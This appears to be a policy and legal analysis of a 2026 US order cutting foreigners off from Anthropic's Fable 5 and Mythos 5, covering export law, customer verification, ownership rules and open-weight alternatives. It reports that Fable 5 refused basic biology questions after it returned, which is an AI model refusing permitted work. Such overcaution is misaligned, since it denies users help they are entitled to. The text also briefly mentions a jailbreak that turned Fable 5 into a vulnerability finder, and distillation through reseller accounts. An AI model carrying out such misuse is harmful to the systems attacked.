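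On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the US government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) adds that Lutnick could bring back the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

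Anthropic described its side of the bargain in more detail:

- Government testers will get earlier access to models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and Anthropic's engineers will work beside them.
- Anthropic will tell the government promptly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and will share its threat intelligence reports before publishing them.
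- It will set up teams for joint research and give the government a large allocation of computing power for testing.
- It will work with the government and other labs towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

The classifier that Anthropic added for Fable 5's return blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. That is well short of safeguards nobody can bypass, so officials either dropped their demand for such safeguards or had never quite made it. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users complained days after the return that Fable 5 was refusing basic biology questions. Anthropic partly made up for the lost trial by including the model in paid subscriptions again until 12 July.

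The promise to report malicious activity affects foreign customers most directly. If the traffic Anthropic keeps suggested that a user at the Lisbon bank was attacking someone's systems, Anthropic might now have to tell the US government. A bank that does its own security testing has reason to ask what counts as malicious, and whether Anthropic would tell the bank first.

### How officials made the decision

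On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence the order was based on, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and who could decide to restore access. They wanted answers by 26 June.

Some answers came in public on 14 July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. His prepared statement, *FY27 BIS Budget*, argued for raising the bureau's enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. It did not mention Anthropic, but committee members did.

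Kessler said that no interagency review had taken place before the June letter and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026). Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but an "is informed" letter doesn't need their formal approval. The Commerce Department could therefore ban every foreigner from a model by itself, while a licence for a single foreign hospital would have gone to other departments for review. Lifting the ban also seems to have involved more agencies than imposing it, since Axios reported on 27 June that the Pentagon and the NSA still had to approve Fable 5's return.

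Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the decision, which he attributed to the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre for AI. Anthropic says, however, that CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards from before and after the shutdown and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI could hold that view and still think the model too dangerous to export, because strong safeguards can fail. But Kessler didn't explain how the centre's work had led to the order, and there was little time for a long study, since Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday and the letter went out on Friday.

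Members of both parties were unhappy with the method. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies. Kessler said he expected public, industry-wide rules for reviewing frontier models, and *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that he presented the June restrictions as a step towards them. He also told the committee that he didn't think more regulation meant more national security. When Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked how the government could make the next lab cooperate with a voluntary scheme, Kessler answered that companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Labs will probably treat the scheme as compulsory after the June restrictions.

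### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Critics suspected another motive. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When the talks failed, the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and named the company a "supply chain risk", a label that no American company had received before. Anthropic challenged the label in court. Sacks had accused the company in October 2025 of stirring up fear to win regulation that suited it.

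Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had worked in the same administration, wrote that he couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

The suspicion of revenge is reasonable. The order singled out Anthropic over results that rivals' models could apparently match, and officials told Fox Business that their dealings with the company had left them with little trust in it. Other facts count against simple revenge. The warning came from one of Anthropic's biggest investors, the Korean affair had given security officials a separate grievance, and Lutnick withdrew the controls after 18 days.

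OpenAI's experience that month is the best evidence against a vendetta toward Anthropic. At the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners and released it widely only in July. OpenAI had no comparable feud with the Pentagon, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had sat beside Trump at a summit in France a few days earlier. An official had already told Axios that any future model more capable than Mythos would have to go through the government first, which suggests a general policy, even if an improvised one. The feud probably affected how quickly officials lost patience with Anthropic on 12 June. Anthropic got a 90-minute deadline after its launch rather than a request beforehand, as OpenAI did.

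## Does export law cover the use of a model over the internet?

The June order had a legal basis only if Anthropic exports something when a foreigner uses its model. Export law applies readily to a model's weights, and it may cover some of a model's answers, such as working attack code. It probably doesn't cover the Lisbon bank's request to have its software checked. Lutnick never explained in public why he thought otherwise, so lawyers have had to reconstruct his theory from the provisions he cited.

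### Military intelligence and emerging technology

Lutnick cited a regulation about foreign military intelligence and a statute about emerging technology, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations restricts exports that would help military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and in a few countries under wider American restrictions, such as Iran and North Korea. It dates from January 2021 and BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*. The current text, BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, defines a military-intelligence user narrowly, as an intelligence or reconnaissance body of the armed services or a national guard, such as Russia's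 GRU. A different section covers civilian spy agencies.

An exporter ordinarily needs a licence under this rule only if it knows where the item will end up. But BIS can also send a letter requiring a licence for "specific exports" whenever it sees an unacceptable risk that the item will reach one of these users. For example, if officials suspected that a Lisbon trading company was a front for the GRU, they could require a licence for sales to that company. In June, BIS required Anthropic to get a licence before serving any foreigner.

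BIS doesn't normally use these letters so broadly. Its letters to chip companies have usually concerned particular buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual reason to worry about foreign military intelligence, but it knows of no precedent for responding to that worry with a licence requirement for every foreign person, regardless of country or use.

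Nationality is a poor guide to who will pass the model on. Officials could answer that any account might be a front, which is plausible given that resellers got Chinese labs into Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts. But a front can just as easily hold an American account, and the order let Anthropic serve every American unchecked while barring the company's own foreign engineers.

The application procedure also fits the bank poorly. To serve the bank, Anthropic would have had to apply through a BIS web portal and supply everything it knew about military-intelligence use of the item. It would have had nothing to report, and BIS would still have started from a presumption of refusal.

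The statute, section 4817 of Title 50, is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the export regulations. It requires the president to run a process across several departments to identify emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and the Commerce Department then controls the technologies identified. Congress expressly allowed interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required", which is the method Lutnick used.

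Lutnick's difficulty is that, in FindLaw's text of the statute, interim controls apply to technology that the interagency process has already identified, and that process must include a period for public comment. The four members of Congress who wrote to him asked whether he had followed it (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, from the Office of Rep. Liccardo). Kessler's claim that the law required no interagency review holds for section 744.22, but section 4817 does seem to require one, unless officials had already identified models like these. Lutnick's best reply is that an interim control would be useless if it had to wait for public comment on a model already on sale. A court might sympathise, but it would have to disregard the requirement that the technology already be identified.

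### What the customer receives

Both provisions apply only to exports and a few related transactions. According to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, the letter covered sending the model out of the United States, moving it between foreign countries, transferring it within one, and releasing it to a foreign person in the United States. These categories are easy to apply to a file.

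The weights are a file, so sending them to a foreign company is plainly an export. A foreign employee in San Francisco who works directly with the weights probably receives controlled technology too, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Rozenshtein agrees that export law applies most clearly to the weights. He adds that controlling them might shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem, and would make foreign talent much harder to recruit in the long run.

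The cloud service Bedrock offered Fable 5 from Stockholm as well as Virginia, so a copy of the weights had presumably gone to Sweden. Sending that copy was an export, but it doesn't follow that Bedrock exports the model again each time the Stockholm copy answers a question from Lisbon.

Customers who use a model over the internet receive its answers but never its weights. Hoefer (2026) points out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that officials built the export rules around separate transfers of an identifiable item, so the rules are an awkward fit for a model that answers anyone at any time.

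For a foreigner inside the United States, the deemed-export rule covers only a "release" of technology or source code, a term BIS defined in a 2016 rule. A foreign person's inspection of an item counts as a release if it reveals technology or source code, but "theoretical or potential access" isn't sufficient, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2016). Hughes Hubbard's *Commerce and State Departments Revise Technology Export Definitions*, another firm's summary, is slightly more cautious and says that a brief look or potential access alone is "not necessarily" enough. An Indian engineer who walks past a machine on a factory tour has probably received no technology, but she has if she reads the manual for building it.

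A programmer who uses Fable 5 sees what the model can do but not its weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review considers it a big stretch to call this a release of the model's technology, and concludes that if it isn't one, the Commerce Department had no authority to restrict foreigners in the United States from using the model.

BIS has come close to answering this question for use from abroad. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use of cloud software isn't an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown wrote on 30 June that the opinions were still on BIS's website and that companies had relied on them widely. BIS can change its position, but Lutnick gave no public argument for doing so in his letter.

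The House seems to have read the law the same way. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to items covered by its rules. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power. The advisory opinions count for more, because one chamber's vote in 2026 is weak evidence of what the whole Congress meant in 2018.

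Anthropic may also have had a defence in the exception for published software. BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) excludes software from the regulations once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, such as when its owner posts it on an open website. Harvard Law Review describes this as a plausible defence for Anthropic because Fable 5 was so widely available. But users could not copy the model or pass it on, so the exception seems weak for hosted access.

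Export regulations don't cover model weights that a lab posts for anyone to copy, but they do cover weights it keeps on its own servers. A commenter on the 2015 draft of the exemption for published material called internet posting a loophole, but BIS confirmed the exemption. BIS kept controls on some published encryption software, so it could presumably do the same for published weights.

### The case for the government

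Export controls have covered software and intangible technology for decades. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless uses this history to make the government's case that, if officials believed a jailbreak would give foreigners hacking abilities, the careful course was to stop access at once and argue about the technical merits later. Hoefer adds that nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. These are good reasons for acting quickly, but they depend on access being an export.

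Distillation might mean that access to a model transfers technology. If a customer can train its own model on the answers, access gives it some of the technology, a little at a time. Anthropic has made it easier for the government to argue this by accusing Chinese labs of distillation.

A Harvard Law Review essay argues that the possibility of distillation shouldn't make access to a model a controlled release, because the law doesn't treat ordinary software that way. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and people can read, but not the object code made from it for computers to run, even though a patient expert can work backwards from object code to source code. The comparison favours the customer even more strongly than the essay claims, since someone with object code has the program, while a customer using a model over the internet doesn't have the model.

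It is unclear whether model weights count as technology, since nobody can read them and they look more like object code than source code. Harvard Law Review and Rozenshtein both still treat them as technology.

The distillation argument is much stronger against a lab that collects millions of answers than against customers in general. Someone who has trained a rival model on Claude's outputs has had much more than theoretical access. The Lisbon bank might send a few hundred requests a month and keep the answers in its bug tracker. The argument therefore supports a licence requirement for heavy users, or for known distillers, better than one for every foreigner.

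Rozenshtein offers the government a better theory, in which the export is the model's answers. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use the items they cover, which include some software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 gives a user in Minsk instructions for building such software, Anthropic has arguably exported controlled technology, just as an American engineer would by emailing the same instructions. This theory avoids the dispute over whether there was a release, because the user plainly has the answer.

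But Lutnick didn't make this argument in his letter. He put the licence requirement on the two models and named no controlled items that their answers would help someone build. Harvard Law Review adds that a ban on access stops answers that don't exist yet, which brings back the problem of potential access. The exception for published information would also exempt many answers. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to find flaws that Anthropic said were already known, and a description of a flaw that anyone can look up is probably not controlled technology.

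Even if a court accepted the theory, it would justify only a control on dangerous answers, and a lab could comply by filtering them out. The legal dispute over Fable 5 therefore depends on whether Anthropic's classifiers were good enough. Rozenshtein thinks the Commerce Department would have had to show that they weren't in order to defend a blanket ban. The theory fits Mythos 5 better, because vetted customers got that model without the classifiers and could ask it for attack code directly. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS may have wanted to control these offensive abilities rather than claim authority over AI models generally. That reading would reassure most foreign customers, but nothing in the order's wording limits it to those abilities.

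### The lawsuit

A customer challenged the order in court eleven days after Lutnick sent it. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, filed *Legion Legaltech v. United States* in Washington on 23 June, and Anthropic was not a party. Legion is an American company, but some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada, so part of its team would have lost access even if Anthropic had kept the models running for Americans. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), and argued that it could never regain the ground it lost to competitors during the suspension.

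Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek a preliminary order blocking enforcement. It claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency powers law used for many sanctions.

Legion dropped the case after the models came back. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of Legion's lawyers as saying that the case "was never just about Legion" and that every company building on American AI faced the same threat. The threat did remain. In Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick attributed the withdrawal of the restrictions to BIS's view of the risk that the models would now reach the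 wrong users, and he conceded nothing about his authority. His letter of 26 June had also lifted the licence requirement for "deemed exports" to approved organisations, which makes sense only if their foreign employees' use of Mythos 5 would otherwise have been an export.

### Other legal routes

The usual way to control a technology is to put it on the Commerce Control List, where each entry describes an item and the reasons for controlling it. The Biden administration added some model weights to the list in January 2025 through the AI Diffusion Rule, which also set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled American innovation, and BIS never enforced it.

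BIS did not formally remove the entry for weights, number 4E091, until 19 November 2026. So when Lutnick claimed power over access to a model in June, his department was declining to enforce its only written control on weights. Enforcing it wouldn't have helped him much, because it covered the weights, which the customers never received.

BIS also has a temporary category, 0Y521, for items it wants to control before it has worked out a permanent entry. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use it to publish the technical thresholds at which a model becomes a concern. Labs could then check their models against the thresholds, and customers could find out in advance which models they might lose access to. This would not settle whether remote use of a model counts as an export, because a listing controls exports of an item but doesn't define what an export is.

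Sanctions law deals with services better than export law does. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict many kinds of dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency, and OFAC's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the Berman Amendment stops the president from using the act to control "informational materials". According to Harvard Law Review, Fable 5 and its answers arguably qualify, and Legion made the same argument in its complaint. OFAC also has no close equivalent of the "is informed" letter, so it would have had to act more slowly or more publicly. Executive Order 13873, a 2019 emergency order on communications technology, is a worse fit because it deals with foreign products coming into the United States.

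As Harvard Law Review notes, the export regulations generally lack the emergency powers law's exception for informational materials. But section 4817, which Lutnick cited, bars the Commerce Department from using it to control any technology that the emergency powers law exempts. If an AI model's answers count as informational materials, half of the order's legal basis was vulnerable for a reason unrelated to release.

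### The November rule on chips

BIS took another approach to remote access later in the year, this time for chips. It already required a licence to ship advanced AI chips to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's, in China. A Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a data centre somewhere else. The rule that took effect on 19 November, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), tries to stop this. (BIS writes "Super Intelligence" throughout where most people write "artificial intelligence", following a presidential order.)

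An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. The rule adds together data centres that share resources over a network, so operators can't avoid it by splitting the work between sites. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also covers later changes of use. If a data centre in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and afterwards rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, it needs a licence even though no chip has moved.

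Data centres that were already doing this have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS promises to judge applications case by case, and it exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. Separately, it now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American parents don't need one if they report their shipments.

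The rule covers physical chips that were exported, so BIS can control their use abroad without claiming that a remote session is itself an export. That makes it a poor precedent for a model hosted in Virginia, where neither chips nor weights are exported. But Morrison Foerster notes that BIS made some contestable claims about whether earlier arrangements of this kind had been lawful, so the agency may read its older powers more broadly than the new text suggests.

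Models running on chips abroad are a harder case. Suppose a lab serves its model from Stockholm to a large Chinese-owned customer in Europe. The customer isn't renting chips, but the data centre runs them on its behalf, and BIS's definition includes providing indirect access to computing power "to or for" such a company. BIS says it is worried about running advanced models as well as training them. Its exemption for recommendation systems also suggests that answering a customer's questions could count, since otherwise the exemption would hardly be needed. Anthropic already turns such customers away under its ownership rule. For a lab with no ownership test, the November rule may be a reason to adopt one, at least for its largest foreign accounts.

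None of this affects the Lisbon bank unless a Chinese company buys it. BIS named the countries it was worried about, set a threshold and gave its reasons. It asked for comments by 19 January 2027, but the rule took effect before that date. The rule didn't include the public rules for frontier models that Kessler had said he expected, and it removed the weights entry from the list.

The Remote Access Security Act, still pending at the end of June, could give BIS the power over remote use that Lutnick seems to have assumed he already had. If it became law, a future letter about a hosted model would no longer depend on stretching the meaning of "release". The Commerce Department would still have to explain how a customer such as a bank in Lisbon is connected to military intelligence.

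## How can a lab tell who a customer is and who owns it?

Anthropic's ownership rule, the June order and BIS's November rule on chips all depend on facts about the customer that a lab can't learn from a request. When the Lisbon bank asks a model to check some code, the lab receives the code, the account's key and a network address. It needs other evidence to find out who uses the account and who owns the company.

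### What each kind of evidence shows

Every request comes with a network address, which usually reveals the country the connection comes from. But the address belongs to the last machine on the route. If a bank runs its software in a rented data centre in Ireland, the address will be Irish. Someone who wants to hide can send traffic through another country, and many honest companies send all their staff's traffic through head office, which can make staff abroad appear to be in the head office's country. Addresses work better for confirming that a request comes from a customer the lab already knows. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts requests only from addresses on an approved list, so a copied key is little use elsewhere.

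A payment card shows which country's bank issued it, and a company invoice gives a name. Both identify the payer, who may be buying for someone else.

Company registration is stronger evidence. Anthropic requires an organisation that wants verification to give its legal name, address and registration number, according to *Identity verification on Claude*. OpenAI may compare the details with official business or tax records, according to *API Organization Verification*. These checks screen out invented companies, but they may not show who ultimately owns a real one. A Portuguese register might show that a Luxembourg holding company owns the bank, and the lab would then have to find out who owns the holding company. Neither lab asks for a list of owners in its instructions, though OpenAI may request official documents that could include one. Ownership can also change after the check.

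An identity document and a matching selfie tie an account to a person, but they don't show who employs that person or who owns the employer. OpenAI accepts documents only from countries it supports, but these can include residence permits. So a Chinese engineer living in Lisbon would apparently fail the check with her Chinese passport but pass it with her Portuguese residence permit.

A lab can see usage patterns only after the customer starts using its models. These patterns exposed the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported, but they are better evidence of what a customer is doing than of who it is. If the Lisbon bank's requests peak in the middle of the night, the users might be in Asia, or the bank might run its code checks after closing.

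A hacker who stole data from South Korean financial firms in September 2026 got past whatever checks Anthropic had. *Papers at the Front Door* (Avis, 2026) recounts that he used Anthropic's Claude Code alongside a free Chinese hacking tool. The security firm CrowdStrike thinks, with moderate confidence, that he may be in Guangdong, where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude. CrowdStrike learned about him from folders he had left open on the internet. Avis concludes that an identity register would have done no better. It probably wouldn't have helped find him, but a document check might have kept him from using Claude.

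### Counting ownership

A lab that knows every shareholder must still decide how to count their stakes. Suppose two excluded companies own 30% and 25% of the bank. The Treasury's 50 percent rule would block the bank because their combined stake is 55%. OFAC adds stakes together this way even when the owners are under different sanctions programmes.

When ownership runs through a chain of companies, the Treasury works down the chain one company at a time. Suppose a blocked company A owns 60% of B, and B owns 60% of C. B is blocked because A owns at least half of it, and B's whole 60% stake then counts toward blocking C. A lab that multiplied the stakes would calculate A's economic share of C as 36% and let C through. With three links of 50% each, the last company would be blocked even though the blocked owner at the top was entitled to only an eighth of its profits.

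The same method can help the customer. ACSS, an association of sanctions specialists, cites an example from OFAC's guidance in which a blocked person owns 25% of A and 25% of B, and A and B each own half of C. C is not blocked, because neither A nor B is. The method makes sense as a rough test of power, since someone with a majority stake at every level can usually decide what the company at the bottom does, and a minority investor usually can't.

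But the Treasury doesn't test for control directly, so a blocked executive can run a company without making it blocked, as long as blocked people own less than half of it. The Treasury still forbids Americans to deal with him when he acts for the company, so a lab could sell to the firm but couldn't accept a contract he had signed.

The Commerce Department's Entity List used to cover only the companies it named. On 30 September 2025, BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), usually called the Affiliates Rule, extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed ones. BIS added direct and indirect stakes together, and it also counted stakes held by unlisted companies that the rule covered. The 55% case and the 60% chain are therefore decided the same way as at the Treasury, but the consequence is milder because a Commerce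 listing restricts only certain items.

| Who owns the customer | Treasury rule | Affiliates Rule, when in force | Anthropic's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two excluded companies, with 30% and 25% | Blocked | Covered | Excluded if Anthropic adds the stakes |
| B with 60%, which excluded A owns by 60% | Blocked | Covered | Excluded if Anthropic counts link by link, and perhaps anyway because of A's control |
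| One excluded company, with exactly 50% | Blocked | Covered | Not over the 50% line, but control may decide it |
| A and B with half each, and an excluded company with 25% of both | Not blocked | Not covered | Probably allowed |

Anthropic's entries are uncertain because its announcement covers indirect ownership, but the company didn't specify there how to calculate it. A customer near the ownership threshold can't work out for itself whether the restriction applies.

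The two government rules also place different requirements on a seller who can't determine who owns a customer. Under the Treasury rule, a seller can face civil penalties without knowing that anything was wrong, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. BIS wrote that its Affiliates Rule created "an affirmative duty to determine the ownership" of the other parties, as the law firm Wiley notes in *Commerce Expands EAR End-User Controls with New "50 Percent Rule"*. A seller who knew that a listed company owned part of another party, but not how much, had to determine the share, find an exception or apply for a licence. If nobody could establish the percentages, the strictest of the possible licence requirements applied, according to the law firm Thompson Coburn (2025).

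The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year in November 2025. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce. During the suspension, the Entity List restricts only the companies and addresses on it, as the law firm Fenwick explains. If the rule returns, it may affect cloud hosting and remote support where the customer gets controlled technology, according to the National Law Review. Whether it would affect a hosted model depends on whether using one is an export, which is unsettled.

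BIS's November rule on chips instead depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. The bank with 30% and 25% owners may have no ultimate parent.

### How many innocent customers a check flags

When few customers must be excluded, even an accurate check can flag mostly the wrong accounts. Suppose a lab has 10 million accounts, 10,000 of which belong to customers it must exclude, and its check catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. The check would flag 9,500 excluded accounts and 99,900 permitted ones, so fewer than 9% of the flagged accounts would belong to excluded customers. If the lab closed every flagged account, it would cut off more than ten permitted accounts for each excluded one and still miss 500 excluded accounts.

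In this example, only one account in a thousand belongs to an excluded customer. For at least half of the flagged accounts to belong to excluded customers, the check would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in a thousand innocent accounts.

A lab can instead treat a flag as a reason to ask for documents. If this second check had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, about 10,000 accounts would fail both, and 90% of them would be correctly flagged. But the errors are probably related, because a professional reseller will have its papers in order for both checks and an honest firm in a country with poor records may fail both. Reviewing all 109,400 flagged accounts at 15 minutes each would also take about 27,000 hours, or a year's work for about 15 people.

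Flags are more often correct in trusted-access programmes, where excluded customers make up a larger share of applicants. If 50 of 1,000 applicants are excluded customers, the same check flags about 57 applicants, and five in six of those flags are correct. This is a good reason to save the most intrusive checks for the strongest capabilities.

### What labs ask for now

In 2025, OpenAI introduced an identity check for organisations that wanted access to some of its advanced models, as Singh (2025) reported in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*. In June 2026, Anthropic was preparing to ask some Claude users for government ID, according to PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026). Anthropic may ask when a customer wants a certain capability, or during what it calls routine integrity checks.

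Customers must pass checks to use the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic verifies every applicant to its cyber programme, which covers Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. An independent bug hunter can get Mythos at the lowest tier by providing a photo ID and perhaps a selfie. Organisations that want Red Team Access must also attest that they run background checks on staff, and they can give it to at most 75 people.

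OpenAI gives individuals looser limits on GPT-6 Sol for security work if they have a paid plan and a physical security key and pass the government ID check that Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes. It loosens the limits on its flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, only for organisations with Daybreak Red approval. Customers without either approval can still use both models with the ordinary safeguards.

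Identity checks reduce customers' privacy. Persona, an outside firm that OpenAI also uses, holds the ID images and selfies that Anthropic's customers submit. Anthropic can look at them, for example to review an appeal, and promises not to train models on them or share them with others unless the law requires it. Foreign customers may reasonably worry about that exception, since the legal demand could come from the government that ordered the June shutdown. According to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*, Anthropic's July 2026 privacy policy also lists facial geometry templates, which Illinois and other jurisdictions treat as biometric data.

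Monitoring what customers type is even more intrusive. Avis cites a researcher who worries that labs can't catch the subtler attempts at distillation without violating everyone's privacy.

The checks also fail because of ordinary errors. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, an applicant couldn't proceed because the software had misread the language of a document, and support couldn't offer another attempt. More recently, OpenAI removed some individuals' Daybreak access after a fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but didn't promise to restore their access.

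### Customers behind other companies

All of this evidence concerns the account holder, who may not be the user. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers that offer labs' models in places the labs don't serve. Among research papers from two 2024 conferences, they found 92 projects that used AI models through a paid connection, 21 of them through an unofficial reseller. They eventually identified 17 resellers behind 187 papers, written mostly by authors in places such as China. Individuals who didn't disclose their identities ran 15 of the 17 resellers.

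When a customer buys through a reseller, the lab sees only the reseller's account, which may have a respectable address and a valid payment card. Buyers can't easily tell which model they are getting either. In one study, 11 of the 24 models tested from three resellers failed a test that compares a model's answers with those of the real one. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 84% on a set of medical questions through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Such tests can't prove that a reseller swapped the model, but some customers who think they have got round a lab's rules are probably using a different model.

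Legitimate intermediaries also hide customers. In the Lisbon example, the lab may know about the Portuguese software firm but have no record of the bank. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that customer checks on computing were meant for a few large buyers running long training jobs, whereas hosted access involves huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent automatically by software. It finds that most of the tools for overseeing such use are commercially available, but they work only if the host cooperates and the user isn't too skilled.

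For its cyber programme, Anthropic requires cloud customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft to also open an Anthropic account and run a command that proves they control their cloud account. This gives Anthropic a record of the customer that it wouldn't otherwise have. There is a gap on Amazon's Bedrock, which doesn't yet support human review of safety warnings. Only organisations that Anthropic has exempted from data retention can currently use the programme there. According to Botcrawl, OpenAI has also warned of limits on access through other companies' platforms, where it can see less about the user and their purpose.

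### Why citizenship is harder than country

A lab can assign a company's account to a country with some confidence because the company has a registered address. But the account's users can differ in citizenship, and the lab may have seen only one administrator's ID. If that ID was a driving licence, which both labs accept, it may not show the administrator's nationality.

The lab would need her immigration status as well as her passport, because permanent residents don't count as foreign under the deemed-export rule. Greenberg Traurig warned companies after the June order that foreign staff and contractors might reach a restricted model through internal tools or autonomous agents without logging in to it. If an engineer sets up an agent and a colleague reads its output, it isn't obvious whose nationality matters.

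To obey another order like June's without shutting everyone out, a lab would need to know which users were eligible before the order arrived. It would have to collect proof of citizenship or residence from individuals who want to keep access. Companies would have to sort their own staff, which may raise problems under discrimination law. Anthropic already has part of what this requires, since administrators on its Enterprise plan can give a capability to some roles and not others, but its cheaper Team plan can't divide users this way. The lab would also have to tie each request to a person, and the cloud companies and software firms between the lab and its users would have to sort their own customers the same way.

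The Commerce Department would have to agree on what proof was enough. With criminal penalties possible, a lab that couldn't rely on an employer's word would probably shut everyone out again. If the department accepted an employer's word, the lab could keep the model available to verified Americans and move everyone else to an older one, as Anthropic already does with requests its classifiers block. Americans who hadn't sent in proof would also lose access to the newer model for a while.

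None of this would help the Lisbon bank, which would lose the model either way, and it might make matters worse. In June, American companies lost Fable 5 along with everyone else, which gave them a reason to want the order lifted. If a lab could sort customers accurately by nationality, an order against foreigners would harm Americans much less, and officials would have less reason to hesitate before issuing one.

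## How much does a cut-off achieve if the customer can switch to an open-weight model?

On 16 June 2026, four days after the US government barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its model GLM-5.2. The bank in Lisbon could have downloaded them that week, and nobody could then have taken them back. GLM-5.2 was weaker than Fable 5, so the order still left the bank worse off, but only by the difference between the model it lost and the best one it could still get. How much a cut-off achieves depends on how large that difference is, how long it lasts, and what the lab or government wanted the cut-off to do.

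### Four aims

A lab or government may cut a customer off to stop a misuse, to slow a rival's training, to give defenders a head start on attackers, or to gain something in a negotiation.

Open-weight models weaken a cut-off most when its aim is to stop misuse. If an attacker can get the same attack code from a free model, closing his account delays him by an afternoon. Anthropic found in June that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could spot the same flaws as the jailbroken Fable 5. If that is right, barring foreigners from Fable 5 did nothing to prevent that particular abuse. A ban can even make matters worse. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, a developer that publishes its weights can no longer monitor or ban users, so a lab that bans a suspected attacker may move him to a model that nobody monitors. Bans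 still work against attacks that only the strongest models can carry out, until open-weight models can carry them out too.

Open-weight models do little to weaken a cut-off meant to slow a rival lab's training. Moonshot, one of the labs that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude, makes some of the best open-weight models itself. To learn from another model's answers, it needs a model stronger than its own, and no open-weight model is much stronger. The main weakness is enforcement, because the accused labs reached Claude through resellers even though Anthropic's rules already excluded them.

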